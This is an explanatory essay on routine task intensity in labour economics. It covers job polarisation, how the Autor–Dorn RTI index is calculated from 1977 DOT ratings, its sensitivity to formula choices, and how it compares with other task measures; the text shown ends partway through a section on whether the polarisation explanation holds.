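# Routine task intensity: how the US index is built and how far it holds in developing countries

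## What is routine work, and why did economists try to measure it?

Labour economists call work routine when it follows explicit rules that someone could write down for a machine to carry out. Adding up a column of figures is routine, while talking a customer out of cancelling an order is not. Since the early 2000s economists have scored occupations by how much routine work they contain. The score, usually called routine task intensity (RTI), rises with an occupation's routine tasks and falls with its non-routine ones. Researchers first built these scores from descriptions of American jobs, to explain a change in rich countries' labour markets that an older theory could not. They have since applied the scores to workers around the world.

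### The shrinking middle

The older theory, skill-biased technical change, holds that new technology raises the demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. It had a good deal of evidence behind it, since the industries and firms that took up computers also employed more college graduates. But Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) pointed out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that the theory only gave this correlation a name. Nobody had explained what computers do, or what people do with them, that makes employers want more graduates.

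The theory also implied that if technology favours skill, and pay roughly reflects skill, employment should grow fastest in the best-paid occupations and slowest in the worst-paid. Goos and Manning (2004), in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, tested this for Britain. They ranked occupations by their median pay in 1979, divided the ranking into ten groups that each held a tenth of all workers, and measured how employment in each group changed over roughly the next two decades. The top two groups grew a lot, as the theory predicted, but the bottom group also grew while the middle shrank, which the theory did not predict.

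Goos and Manning called this pattern job polarisation, in which high-paid and low-paid occupations grow at the expense of those in between. The British losses came mainly from clerical jobs and skilled manual jobs in manufacturing, while the gains came from professional and managerial work and from low-paid services. Well-paid jobs grew much more than low-paid ones, but skill-biased technical change could not explain the growth at the bottom. That growth persisted when Goos and Manning counted hours instead of people, looked at men and women separately, or ranked jobs by their pay at the end of the period.

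In the United States, low-paid service jobs such as home health aide, cleaner and kitchen worker grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, find that this growth stopped after 2010, probably because labour became more expensive. They also find that in recent years employment has fallen in both low-paid and middle-paid occupations and risen in high-paid ones. So polarisation describes particular decades in particular countries, and it is best not to treat it as a law of technological progress. The decline in routine office work has lasted longer, with secretarial and administrative jobs and back-office work such as billing losing more than half their share of US employment since 1990.

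### Tasks that follow rules

To answer the question about computers, Autor and colleagues considered what the machines can do. They started with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. A modern computer is immensely faster, but like the loom, it carries out stored instructions that specify what to do in every contingency. A computer can therefore take over a task once somebody has spelled out the rules for it. Autor and colleagues called such tasks routine.

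Much of what people do is hard to treat this way, because people often cannot state the rules they follow. Autor and colleagues took this point from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that we know more than we can tell. Studying the theory of the motor car, for example, cannot replace a driver's skill. They therefore counted driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as non-routine, though most adults do both easily.

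A bookkeeper records payments, totals accounts and checks that two sets of figures agree. The work takes training and care, and a mistake can be expensive, but a program can do nearly all of it. Autor and colleagues wrote that computers had already taken over the calculating and coordinating functions of workers such as bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, new technology created a huge demand for clerks to process information. The computer was the first machine that could do the processing itself.

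The manager spends the day deciding whether to open a second branch, persuading a supplier to wait for payment, and sorting out a quarrel between two members of staff. The later literature calls this kind of problem-solving, analytical or managerial work "abstract tasks". The computer complements this work. The manager still makes the decisions, but the computer provides up-to-date sales figures at almost no cost, and a person who is good at making decisions can do more with them.

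The cleaner's work isn't routine in the economists' sense, though it may well be monotonous. A cleaner has to see what is dirty, get around furniture that was somewhere else yesterday, and tell rubbish from something a person left on the floor. These are manual tasks, meaning physical work that needs adaptation to its surroundings. Autor and colleagues expected computers to do little either to replace such work or to make it more productive.

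A lot of manual work is routine, so the word "manual" can mislead. A worker who fits the same windscreen to the same car body all day follows a fixed procedure that a robot can also follow. Whether a machine can do a job depends as much on the surroundings as on the activity. A machine can often do work that seems to need sight and judgement if the employer first makes the environment predictable, roughly as an assembly line does.

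The 2003 list of non-routine tasks is also dated. It included medical diagnosis and legal writing, and AI systems now do a fair amount of both. Deming and colleagues explain that machine-learning systems infer implicit rules from patterns in data instead of following instructions a programmer wrote in advance. "Routine" therefore refers to the work that conventional software and machinery could take over, and was never meant to cover everything a machine might one day do.

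### From tasks to wages and jobs

Autor and colleagues put their argument into a small model. Let R be the routine work that people do, N their non-routine work, and C the computer power that firms buy. Output is then

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much non-routine work counts in production. R and C stand inside the same bracket because the model treats them as interchangeable: a unit of computer power does exactly what a unit of routine labour does. An employer will therefore pay no more for the labour than for the computer. When the price of computing falls by 10 per cent, so does the wage for a unit of routine work.

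Non-routine work is outside the bracket, and it becomes more valuable as routine inputs become cheaper and more plentiful. For each 1 per cent fall in the price of computing, the non-routine wage rises relative to the routine wage by 1/β per cent, or 2 per cent if β is one half. Some workers respond by moving from routine to non-routine tasks. Firms buy more than enough computers to replace the routine work those workers did, so the economy produces more routine work, such as bookkeeping, with fewer people doing it.

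The US data fit reasonably well. Across 140 industries, those that relied more on routine tasks in 1960, before computers had spread, tended to use computers more in 1997. An industry with a routine share 10 percentage points higher tended to rank about 19 points higher in computer use on a scale from 0 to 100, although the routine share accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between industries. Autor and colleagues also tracked tasks across the whole workforce, measuring each kind against its 1960 distribution. Between 1970 and 1998, routine cognitive work, such as bookkeeping, fell by 8.7 points on that scale and routine manual work by 4.3. Analytical work rose by 6.8 points and interactive work, which includes managing people, by 11.5. Both kinds of routine work had been rising in the 1960s, so the timing is consistent with computers being the cause.

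The model covers only routine and abstract tasks, so it leaves out work such as cleaning. It also doesn't specify where either kind of task falls on the pay scale, so it does not by itself predict polarisation. Goos and Manning filled this gap by matching the American task scores to US workers in 1983 and dividing the workers into thirds by wage. In the best-paid third, 88 per cent were in jobs with above-average demands for non-routine cognitive work, against 17 per cent in the worst-paid third. Routine work was most common in the middle third, where 63 per cent had jobs with above-average routine cognitive demands and 58 per cent had jobs with above-average routine manual demands. Non-routine manual work was most common in the bottom third. So if computers replace routine tasks, middle-paid workers are hit hardest.

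This theory explains the decline of middle-paid jobs better than the growth of low-paid ones. Computers do not make cleaners much more productive, so the theory does not directly explain why there are more of them. Goos and Manning turned to William Baumol's older idea that services absorb a growing share of the workforce because productivity grows more slowly there than in factories. Pay is harder to reconcile with the theory. If employers wanted more cleaners relative to clerks, cleaners' wages should have risen relative to clerks' wages, but in Britain the worst-paid jobs fell further behind. The American task data do not quite fit either, since non-routine manual work declined in every decade from 1960, though the decline had almost stopped by the 1990s.

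In *Lousy and lovely jobs*, the later published version of the British study, Goos and Manning (2007) still prefer the routine-task account to skill-biased technical change, but allow that other factors may matter. They attribute about half of the widening pay gap between the top and the middle to polarisation, and a third of the gap between the middle and the bottom. The routine-task account seems to explain well which jobs declined, but to explain everything else only partly.

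### Why researchers score occupations

Measuring routine work requires knowing what tasks people do, which official statistics rarely record. A task is a unit of work that produces something, such as entering an invoice. A skill is a capability that a worker brings to tasks, such as arithmetic. An occupation is a job title that covers a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, may also chase late payers and warn the owner that cash is running low. Computers take over individual tasks, and whether the occupation then shrinks depends on its other tasks.

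Censuses and labour force surveys ask people their occupation. The British Labour Force Survey, for example, asks what their main job was in a given week, and a coder gives the answer a numerical code. Researchers can learn from these data how many bookkeepers a country had in 1980, but not how many hours they spent on ledgers. Some surveys ask workers about their activities, including early ones in Germany and Britain, but few go back far or cover many countries.

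Economists usually measure routine work by turning a description of what each occupation involves into a score, which they assign to everyone in that occupation. Scoring captures the similarity between office clerks and machine operators, who both follow fixed procedures, whereas sorting jobs under broad headings such as "clerical" and "production" would separate them.

The drawback is that every bookkeeper gets the same score, whatever the particular job is like. A score from a single year also does not reflect later changes in the work. Such changes matter even within one country. Autor and colleagues compared American job descriptions from 1977 and 1991 and found that tasks had shifted within occupations whose names had stayed the same. These shifts accounted for almost half of the estimated effect of changing tasks on the demand for college graduates.

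### Where the information comes from

Five sources come up again and again in this field, and they differ in who does the describing.

The Dictionary of Occupational Titles, or DOT, is the oldest of these sources. The US Department of Labor first published it in 1939 to help public employment offices match people to vacancies, and updated it in 1949, 1965, 1977 and 1991. Government examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 scales, from training time to physical demands. The best-known RTI index, by David Autor and David Dorn, uses the 1977 edition.

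O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, replaced the DOT in 1998 and now covers about 900 occupations. Job analysts supplied its first ratings, according to *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*, and surveys of workers and occupational experts have updated them since. The Department of Labor surveys workers at randomly sampled businesses, covering about 200 occupations a year. O\*NET's *What's New?* lists 218 updated occupations in the August 2026 release.

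The International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) groups jobs into occupations but contains no task scores. The International Labour Organization maintains it, and the version in general use dates from 2008. National statistical offices assign ISCO codes from what people tell them about their jobs, using one digit for broad groups and up to four for detailed occupations.

PIAAC is a survey of adult skills run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Interviewers test adults' reading and arithmetic and ask those with jobs what they do at work and how often. The first cycle began in 2011 and the second in 2022. Most participating countries are high-income, but some are middle-income, including Peru, which took part in 2017.

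Workers in low- and middle-income countries answer similar questions in STEP, the World Bank's skills survey. The survey began in the early 2010s, and Ghana was among the early participants. Most of its samples are urban, so they leave out many farmers.

For most developing countries and most years, however, researchers have only occupation codes, so they have borrowed American scores. Goos and Manning had already done this for Britain, expecting British occupations to involve much the same tasks as American ones. That is plausible for two rich industrial economies, but a bookkeeper in Accra or Lima can have the same code as one in Chicago, whether the accounts are kept in a software package or a paper ledger. It is therefore unclear whether scores based on descriptions of US jobs can describe work in Ghana or Peru.

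## How is the Autor–Dorn index calculated?

The index comes from *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs* (Autor and Dorn, 2012), a study of why low-paid service work spread in the United States after 1980. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2013, and the index is usually cited with that date. The calculation reduces five ratings from the 1977 edition of the DOT to a routine, a manual and an abstract score for each occupation. A short formula then combines these scores into one number, the RTI. The arithmetic is easy, but several steps involve a choice that affects which jobs appear routine.

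### Five ratings from the dictionary

Autor and colleagues chose the five ratings from the DOT's scales for their 2003 study. To choose them, they read the scales' definitions, looked at average ratings by occupation, and went through the examples in the *Handbook for Analyzing Jobs*, the manual government examiners followed when rating jobs.

| DOT rating | What it measures | Examples from the handbook | Score it feeds |
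|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits, tolerances, or standards | Adapting to work that has to meet limits or standards precisely | Running a billing machine; checking the size of bottles with gauges; preparing and verifying voter lists | Routine |
| Finger dexterity | Moving the fingers and handling small objects quickly or accurately | Attaching hands to watch faces; sewing on fasteners; packing eggs and fruit | Routine |
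| Eye-hand-foot coordination | Moving hand and foot together in response to what one sees | Driving a bus; tending beef cattle; pruning trees | Manual |
| Direction, control and planning | Taking responsibility for directing, controlling or planning an activity | Designing buildings; prosecuting a case in court; commanding a fishing crew | Abstract |
| GED Math (general educational development, mathematics) | The level of mathematics the job needs | From adding two-digit numbers, through working out interest, to analysing the aerodynamics of aircraft | Abstract |

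Many of the examples under the two routine ratings fit the economists' definition well. Someone who runs a billing machine copies figures from office records by a fixed procedure, and someone who checks the size of bottles uses a gauge. But every rating in the table describes what a job demands of the worker, not the number of tasks or the hours spent on them. Economists infer that a job consists largely of following rules because it demands precision and nimble fingers, and this inference is more reliable for some jobs than for others.

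The manual rating covers only the coordinated movement of hands and feet. A bus driver does this all day, while someone who works with both hands at a bench hardly does it at all. In the handbook, tending a machine that crimps eyelets is at the bottom of the scale, driving a bus is one step up, flying a passenger plane is two steps up, and gymnastics is at the top.

Autor and Dorn group the five ratings into three scores, as Autor had already done in a 2006 paper with Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney:

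R (routine) = (set limits + finger dexterity) / 2

M (manual) = eye-hand-foot coordination

A (abstract) = (direction, control and planning + GED Math) / 2

Because R and A are each a simple average of two ratings, a high rating on one can offset a low rating on the other. For example, a ship's captain who scored 8 for directing people and 2 for mathematics would have an abstract score of 5, the same as a technician who scored 5 on both.

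Other ratings would also have been defensible. To check their results, Autor and colleagues replaced each rating with a blend of four related ones. With either version, industries that adopted computers faster in the 1990s moved away from routine work and towards non-routine work. For the 1980s, however, the estimated link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work was about two thirds smaller with the blended ratings, and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

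### From 12,000 jobs to 330 occupations

The DOT divides work much more finely than the US census, which uses around 450 occupation codes. To score each census occupation, Autor and colleagues needed to know which DOT jobs its members held. They found this in a file from the April 1971 Current Population Survey, a regular survey of American households. Experts had given a DOT code to each of the 60,441 workers in the file.

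Because workers had both a census occupation code and a DOT code, Autor and colleagues could average the DOT scores of the workers in each census occupation. For example, if three quarters of the workers in an occupation hold a DOT job with a finger-dexterity score of 8, and the rest hold one with a score of 4, the occupation's score is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.

The workers in the file held 3,886 DOT jobs, spread over 411 census occupations, so the scores for a typical occupation are averages over about nine DOT jobs. About two thirds of the dictionary's entries don't affect the scores, because nobody in the sample held those jobs. The averages can also hide systematic differences, such as those between men and women, who tended to hold different DOT jobs within the same census occupation. Autor and colleagues therefore calculated separate scores for men and women, but the Autor–Dorn formula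 uses one set of scores per occupation.

Because the Census Bureau revises its occupation codes, following occupations over time requires matching old codes to new ones. The codes changed so much between 1970 and 1980 that Autor and colleagues could not build a conversion table. They instead used a file of 122,141 people from the 1980 census whose jobs had codes under both systems. Autor and Dorn adapted a crosswalk (a table that translates one set of codes into another) by Peter Meyer and Anastasiya Osborne. Dorn corrected errors in it that could give a false picture of employment trends in a few low-wage occupations. Researchers can follow the resulting 330 occupations consistently from 1980 to 2005, and many but not all of them back to 1950.

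Later researchers do not have to repeat these steps, because David Dorn's data page, *Data Access Policy*, offers the finished routine, manual and abstract scores for download, along with crosswalks for every US census from 1950 to 2010. This probably helps explain why the index is used so widely. It also lets a researcher attach the scores to a new dataset in an afternoon without looking at the 1977 ratings they are based on.

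### The formula

Autor and Dorn put the three scores on a scale from zero to ten and combine them like this:

RTI = ln R − ln M − ln A

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The scores are fixed at their 1980 values, so the index can show routine work declining in a town only if people there move out of routine occupations.

Three occupations with invented scores show how the formula works:

| Occupation (invented scores) | R | M | A | ln R − ln M − ln A | RTI |
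|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1.79 − 0 − 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Driver | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1.10 − 1.61 − 0 | −0.51 |
| Manager | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1.10 − 0 − 1.95 | −0.85 |

As expected, the clerk has the most routine job of the three. The driver and the manager have the same routine score. Both rank well below the clerk on the index, the driver because of the manual score and the manager because of the abstract score.

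Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing, so the formula is the same as

RTI = ln( R / (M × A) )

A job can get a high RTI by having a lot of routine work or by having very little manual or abstract work. For example, a lift attendant with invented scores of 2 for routine, 0.5 for manual and 1 for abstract has an RTI of ln(2 / (0.5 × 1)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The attendant therefore ranks as more routine than the clerk, despite having only a third of the clerk's routine score.

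A different formula would have ranked the clerk as more routine than the attendant. In 2003 Autor and colleagues measured how routine an industry was by dividing its routine scores by the total of all its task scores. Applied to the three scores here, that method gives the clerk 6/9, or 0.67, and the attendant 2/3.5, or 0.57. The ranking changes because the Autor–Dorn index in effect divides the routine score by the product of the other two, so a manual or abstract score close to zero raises the index sharply, though it would barely affect a total.

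The formula divides one routine score by the product of two non-routine scores, so raising all three in the same proportion makes a job look less routine. An occupation with a 1 on all three scales has an RTI of zero. An occupation with a 5 on all three has the same balance between the three kinds of work, but its RTI is ln(5/25), or −1.61, which is lower than the invented manager's. The index therefore partly measures how undemanding a job is, as well as how routine it is.

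The formula doesn't work for scores of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An occupation with no manual content, for example, would have an infinitely high RTI. Autor and Dorn therefore give the 5 per cent of workers with the lowest manual scores the score at the fifth percentile, and do the same for abstract scores. This floor keeps every logarithm finite, but its level also affects how routine those jobs appear. Halving the floor would raise the RTI of every job on it by 0.69.

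The scale from zero to ten is only a convention. Autor and colleagues warned in 2003 that the DOT ratings have no natural units and that researchers cannot safely treat them as quantities. A job rated 4 for finger dexterity, for example, doesn't necessarily require twice the dexterity of a job rated 2, so they converted the ratings into percentile ranks. The Autor–Dorn formula, however, uses ratios, which are meaningful only if the numbers represent quantities.

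Multiplying a task score by a constant does not change how occupations rank, but moving its zero point can. If every occupation's routine score doubled, every RTI would rise by ln 2 and the ranking would stay the same. Measuring all three scores from zero to a hundred instead of zero to ten would also leave the ranking unchanged. Adding 1 to every score in the examples above, however, makes the clerk's RTI ln(7/6), or 0.15, and the attendant's ln(3/3), or zero, so the clerk now ranks above the attendant. Since the DOT's ratings have no natural zero, it is hard to say which ranking is right.

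### Which occupations come out as routine?

The real scores look mostly sensible. Autor and Dorn list the ten occupations with the highest RTI, the ten low-skill occupations with the lowest, and the ten high-skill occupations with the lowest. They count an occupation as low-skill if workers without a college education made up a larger share of it than of the whole workforce in 1980. They leave out small occupations, farm work, supervisors and residual categories.

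| Rank | Highest RTI | Lowest RTI, low-skill | Lowest RTI, high-skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Butchers and meat cutters | Bus drivers | Firefighters |
| 2 | Secretaries and stenographers | Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Police and detectives |
| 3 | Payroll and timekeeping clerks | Waiters and waitresses | Primary school teachers |
| 4 | Bank tellers | Truck, delivery and tractor drivers | Property and real estate managers |
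| 5 | File clerks | Door-to-door and street sellers | Secondary school teachers |
| 6 | Cashiers | Carpenters | Electrical engineers |
| 7 | Typists | Telecom and line installers and repairers | Physicians |
| 8 | Pharmacists | Housekeepers, maids and cleaners | Computer systems analysts |
| 9 | Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Health and nursing aides | Civil engineers |
| 10 | Postal clerks | Electricians | Industrial engineers |

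Eight of the ten most routine occupations are office or counter jobs, where computers took over a lot of work. The low-skill list is mostly driving, cleaning, repair and service jobs, which, according to the routine-task theory, computers should not take over.

The high RTI scores of butchers and pharmacists look odder, but the formula suggests an explanation. Cutting meat and counting tablets both require accurate fingers, and a prescription sets an exact standard, so the routine scores are probably high. Both jobs also involve standing with little for the feet to do, which probably lowers the manual score and so raises the RTI further. How pharmacists move their hands and feet doesn't establish whether their work is routine in the economists' sense.

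Autor and Dorn treat three broad occupational groups as specialised in routine tasks: clerical and retail sales jobs, precision production and craft jobs, and machine operators and assemblers. Managers and professionals specialise in abstract tasks, while transport, construction, mechanical, mining and farm workers specialise in manual tasks.

### From occupations to places

Autor and Dorn wanted to compare places, so they needed to know how much routine work each part of the country had. They did not average the RTI of local workers. Instead, they ranked all occupations by RTI and went down the list from the top until they had covered a third of US employment in 1980. These occupations count as routine and the rest do not. The routine employment share of a place is then

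routine share = hours worked in routine occupations / hours worked in all occupations

If people in a town work a million hours a week and 350,000 of those are in routine occupations, its routine share is 0.35.

The cutoff makes the measure less sensitive to some of the problems above. An occupation with an absurdly high RTI because of a manual score near the minimum counts no more than one that barely makes the top third. Changes in ranking matter only if they move an occupation across the cutoff. But two occupations with almost the same RTI can fall on opposite sides, and the measure then treats one as fully routine and the other as not routine at all.

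Autor and Dorn calculate the index for 722 commuting zones, which together cover the US mainland. Each zone is a group of counties where many people live in one county and work in another. Public census files do not record a person's commuting zone, only a different area within the state. Most of these areas (81 per cent in the 2000 census) lie entirely within one zone. Where an area straddles a boundary, Autor and Dorn divide its residents between the zones in proportion to population. They had to skip the 1960 census because it does not identify any area smaller than a state.

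The average routine share in 1980 was 0.33 because the cutoff classifies a third of that year's employment as routine. The spread across commuting zones was fairly narrow. The share was 0.294 at the 20th percentile and 0.365 at the 80th, a difference of about 7 percentage points.

### What did Autor and Dorn use it for?

The routine-task theory explained the loss of middle-paid jobs better than the growth of low-paid ones, and Autor and Dorn set out to explain that growth. It came largely from service occupations: waiters, cleaners, guards, home health aides, hairdressers and others who help or look after people. (The "service sector" is a far larger category that includes banks and hospitals.) Between 1980 and 2005, service occupations rose from 9.9 to 12.9 per cent of all hours worked in the United States. Among workers with no more than a high school education, the share rose from 12.9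 to 19.8 per cent. Wages also grew faster in service occupations than in other low-skill jobs, so it seems unlikely that the growth came simply from more desperate workers taking these jobs.

In Autor and Dorn's model, people without a college education can do routine work producing goods or manual work in services. As in the 2003 model, cheaper computers push down the routine wage, but here the people who leave routine work switch to services. Their pay then depends on how willing consumers are to replace services with goods. If shoppers would buy more gadgets in place of restaurant meals and haircuts, cheaper goods would draw spending away from services and leave little demand for the extra waiters and hairdressers. Demand for services keeps up if shoppers want both.

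In the model, service wages eventually rise relative to routine wages if computers can replace routine workers more easily than goods can replace services in people's spending. For service wages to keep up with graduates' wages as well, a stricter condition must hold: the elasticity of substitution between goods and services must be one or less. This means that when services become 1 per cent more expensive relative to goods, people reduce their purchases of services relative to goods by no more than 1 per cent.

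Nobody can import a haircut, so this adjustment has to happen locally. Zones with a lot of routine work to lose should therefore have seen the fastest growth in service jobs. Autor and Dorn tested this over three periods, 1980 to 1990, 1990 to 2000 and 2000 to 2005. The outcome was the change per decade in the share of non-college employment that was in service occupations. Their main estimate is

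change in service share = 0.192 × routine share at the start + state effect + period effect

With state and period effects, the comparison is essentially between zones in the same state at the same time. The standard error on 0.192 is 0.035, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Multiplying 0.192 by 0.071, the gap between the zones at the 20th and 80th percentiles, gives a difference in service share growth of about 1.4 percentage points per decade in favor of the zone with more routine work. This is a big difference, because the national service share was growing by about 2.8 points per decade.

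A correlation like this could be misleading if something else had temporarily raised a zone's routine share and also affected its service jobs. Autor and Dorn therefore used only the part of the routine share that they could predict from the zone's industries in 1950. They combined each zone's mix of industries with the mix of occupations that each industry employed nationally. A zone full of industries that needed many clerks and machine operators in 1950, long before cheap computers, was likely to have a high routine share decades later. The prediction gets weaker with time. A zone with a predicted share 1 point higher had an actual share about 1.1 points higher in 1950, 0.5 in 1980 and 0.3 in 2000.

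This method rules out short-lived local shocks, but places with a certain industrial past may still have differed in some lasting way that also encouraged service jobs. Autor and Dorn looked at several possible explanations, including offshoring, immigration, an ageing population, more women in work, the decline of manufacturing and richer households paying for more help. They found some support for many of these, but none seemed to play a leading role.

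The effect varies across service jobs. Restaurant and other food work, together with cleaning and gardening of buildings and grounds, account for about two thirds of the total effect. The effect is practically zero for health aides and similar workers, although they were one of the groups that grew most nationally, from 1.9 to 3.0 per cent of non-college employment. The loss of routine work nearby therefore does not seem to explain their growth.

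Zones with more routine work also adopted computers faster, and their workforces became more divided by education. In a zone at the 80th percentile, the share of college graduates rose by about 3.4 points more per decade than in one at the 20th, and the share of high school dropouts by about 2 points more, while the groups in between shrank. Autor and Dorn attribute this partly to migration; they argue that new jobs at both ends attracted people from elsewhere. The evidence is good for graduates, who were clearly overrepresented among people arriving from other states. The estimate for dropouts is in the same direction but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

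### Does the result depend on the recipe?

With so many choices in the calculation, it is natural to ask how much they matter, and Autor and Dorn tried six other versions. In three of them they changed the formula:

| Formula | Coefficient | Extra growth in service share, 80th v. 20th percentile (points per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| ln R − ln M − ln A (main version) | 0.192 | 1.37 |
| Without the abstract score: ln R − ln M | 0.165 | 1.45 |
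| Finger dexterity alone as R | 0.203 | 1.33 |
| Set limits alone as R | 0.174 | 1.36 |

The versions are best compared on the last column, because the spread of routine shares between zones differs from version to version and the coefficient changes to offset the difference. In the remaining three versions, Autor and Dorn kept the formula but changed how they measured the routine share. They counted the top 40 per cent or the top 25 per cent of employment as routine instead of the top third, or counted only workers without a college education. The extra growth in these versions was between 1.34 and 1.55 points.

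The US result therefore holds under quite different formulas. Either half of the routine score alone gives nearly the same answer, which is particularly reassuring because the two halves measure such different things. But this test uses averages over whole zones, where a few misplaced occupations can make little difference, so it cannot show whether pharmacists belong on the list. All seven versions also subtract the logarithm of the same eye-hand-foot score and take their ratings from the 1977 dictionary, so their agreement is no evidence that either choice is a good one.

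## How well does the index capture routine work in the United States?

When a researcher applies the Autor–Dorn index to Ghana or Peru, any flaws it has in the United States carry over. The index may have measured routine work in the United States poorly from the start, it may have gone out of date there, and it may hide large differences between Americans with the same job title. These problems would not be specific to developing countries, so it makes sense to look for them first in the United States, where examiners rated the jobs.

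### Do exact standards and nimble fingers make work routine?

Neither of the two ratings in the routine score directly measures whether someone could write down the rules for a job. The set-limits rating is high when a worker has to meet an exact standard, but a standard describes the result, not the method. A violin maker may work to a fraction of a millimetre and still decide afresh how to carve each piece of wood. Finger dexterity is an even weaker measure. Haslberger (2023) points out in *Rethinking the measurement of occupational task content* that musicians and artisans often need a great deal of it, so it doesn't reliably indicate that work is repetitive or easy to automate.

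The ratings can also miss work that follows rules but requires neither precision nor finger dexterity. For example, a guard who admits only people on a list follows a very simple rule, but an examiner would have little reason to rate the job highly on either scale.

Butchers, who have the highest RTI, and pharmacists, who rank eighth, show the opposite error. A pharmacist follows written rules when counting tablets or checking a dose against a table, but not when working out why a patient feels worse. A butcher cuts to a standard but has to adjust to differences between carcasses. The two routine ratings measure the precision these jobs require but not the judgement.

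Autor and Dorn remark that technical and scientific jobs get routine scores that are too high. The abstract score offsets this for some of them, because a higher abstract score lowers RTI. Engineers have to work within exact limits, but they also need a lot of mathematics, and three kinds of engineer are among the high-skill occupations with the lowest RTI. The offset is smaller for a laboratory technician who works to the same limits with less mathematics and less responsibility.

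Haslberger also objects that the ratings barely cover repetition, which Autor and colleagues mentioned in their 2003 description of routine tasks. This objection seems weaker, because repetition is at best a clue to whether anyone can spell out a task's rules. A program can do a calculation that a firm needs only once a year, and cleaning can be monotonous without being routine.

Job advertisements offer a rough check on the ratings. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, took the text of 7.8 million advertisements from three newspapers and counted words that suggest each type of task. Their word lists came from earlier research on German workers, and they added synonyms. They then compared the counts for 1977 with the DOT ratings across occupations:

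| DOT rating | Type of task in the advertisements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GED Math | Non-routine analytic | 0.79 |
| Eye-hand-foot coordination | Non-routine manual | 0.39 |
| Set limits, tolerances, or standards | Routine cognitive | 0.34 |
| Direction, control and planning | Non-routine interactive | 0.16 |
| Finger dexterity | Routine manual | 0.02 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none, so the finger dexterity rating is practically unrelated to the routine manual work that employers advertised. But the low correlation may be due as much to the word list as to the rating. The routine manual list includes "equipment", and mechanical engineers and design engineers are among the five job titles with the most routine manual words. Neither measure is reliable enough to show whether the other is right.

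### Do other measures rank jobs in the same way?

The large number of alternatives to the DOT ratings is part of the problem. O\*NET has about 400 rating scales, far more than the DOT. Mihaylov and Tijdens (2019) write in *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content* that there are nearly as many O\*NET task measures as papers using O\*NET.

One of the best-known sets of measures comes from a 2011 handbook chapter by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, which combined sixteen O\*NET items into five task scores. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2015) used just two items to measure routine work. *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics* (Consoli, Marin and colleagues, 2023) used ratings that exist in both the DOT and O\*NET to follow occupations from one to the other.

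Mihaylov and Tijdens used the 3,264 short task descriptions in the ISCO-08 classification of occupations instead of rating scales. They read each one, judged whether computer-controlled technology could do the task, and calculated what share of each occupation's tasks was routine. Haslberger used workers' answers to a survey of working conditions that covers European countries.

| Measure | What counts as routine | Where the information comes from |
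|---|---|---|
| Autor–Dorn | Working to set limits; finger dexterity | US examiners, 1977 |
| Acemoglu and Autor | Repeating the same tasks, being exact, structured work; a pace set by equipment, controlling machines, repetitive motions | O\*NET |
| Deming | How automated the job is; how important it is to repeat the same activities | O\*NET, 1998 |
| Consoli and colleagues | Clerical perception or knowledge; manual dexterity | DOT and O\*NET, 1977 to 2012 |
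| Mihaylov and Tijdens | Tasks that computer-controlled technology could do | ISCO-08 task descriptions |
| Haslberger | Repetitive movements, short repetitive tasks, monotony, precise quality standards | European workers, 2000 to 2015 |

Mihaylov and Tijdens's measure is closest to the definition of routine work, because they assessed whether a machine could do each task. But it relies on their judgement of the technology of the time, and it counts the tasks on a list without regard to how long each one takes. Acemoglu and Autor's item on structured work is also fairly close to the definition.

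The O\*NET question about how automated a job is has a different weakness. A job may score high because machines already do the rule-following tasks, leaving the worker with the rest. By Deming's measure, airline pilots and software developers are in the more routine half of occupations.

Economists disagree about whether dexterity indicates routine work. Acemoglu and Autor count O\*NET's manual dexterity item as a sign of non-routine manual work, while Consoli and colleagues count it as a sign of routine manual work. Both choices are understandable, because an assembly-line packer and a plumber both need good hands, but only the packer follows a fixed procedure.

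Individual occupations can rank very differently depending on the measure. Deming lists several that are at least 50 percentiles more routine by the DOT measure than by the O\*NET one, including pharmacists, dental assistants, tilers, and telecom and line installers. Taxi drivers, bus drivers, refuse collectors and computer scientists are much more routine by the O\*NET measure.

The telecom installers are a puzzle because they have one of the lowest scores on the full Autor–Dorn index. Deming describes the DOT index as a combination of set limits and finger dexterity, so the comparison was probably with the routine score alone, before Autor and Dorn's formula subtracts for manual and abstract work. If so, the installers' low RTI comes entirely from the subtraction. The pharmacists score as very routine with or without it.

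The measures agree better across broad groups of occupations. Haslberger ranked 26 groups on the Autor–Dorn index and on the European one, and found a correlation of about 0.78 between the two rankings. The scores match less well than the rankings, with the Autor–Dorn index accounting for only about 35 per cent of the variation in the European scores. Mihaylov and Tijdens report moderate to strong positive correlations between their own measure and three earlier indices, including Acemoglu and Autor's but not the Autor–Dorn index.

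Managers and professionals score as the least routine on each index in Haslberger's comparison. The indices differ most on office clerks, who have the highest score of any group on the Autor–Dorn index but are just below the median on Haslberger's, behind weavers, assemblers and printing-machine operators. Part of the difference must be due to time, since a clerk in 2015 did less copying and filing than one in 1977. Part is also due to the survey, which asked about monotony and repeated arm movements. Both are common in factories, but a clerk can follow written rules all day without much of either.

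### Does the explanation of polarisation survive?

Economists find polarisation by ranking occupations by pay, so the finding does not depend on any of these measures. The measures matter for the explanation, which is that computers replaced routine work, which was mostly in the middle of the pay scale, and the people who lost that work moved into non-routine service jobs.

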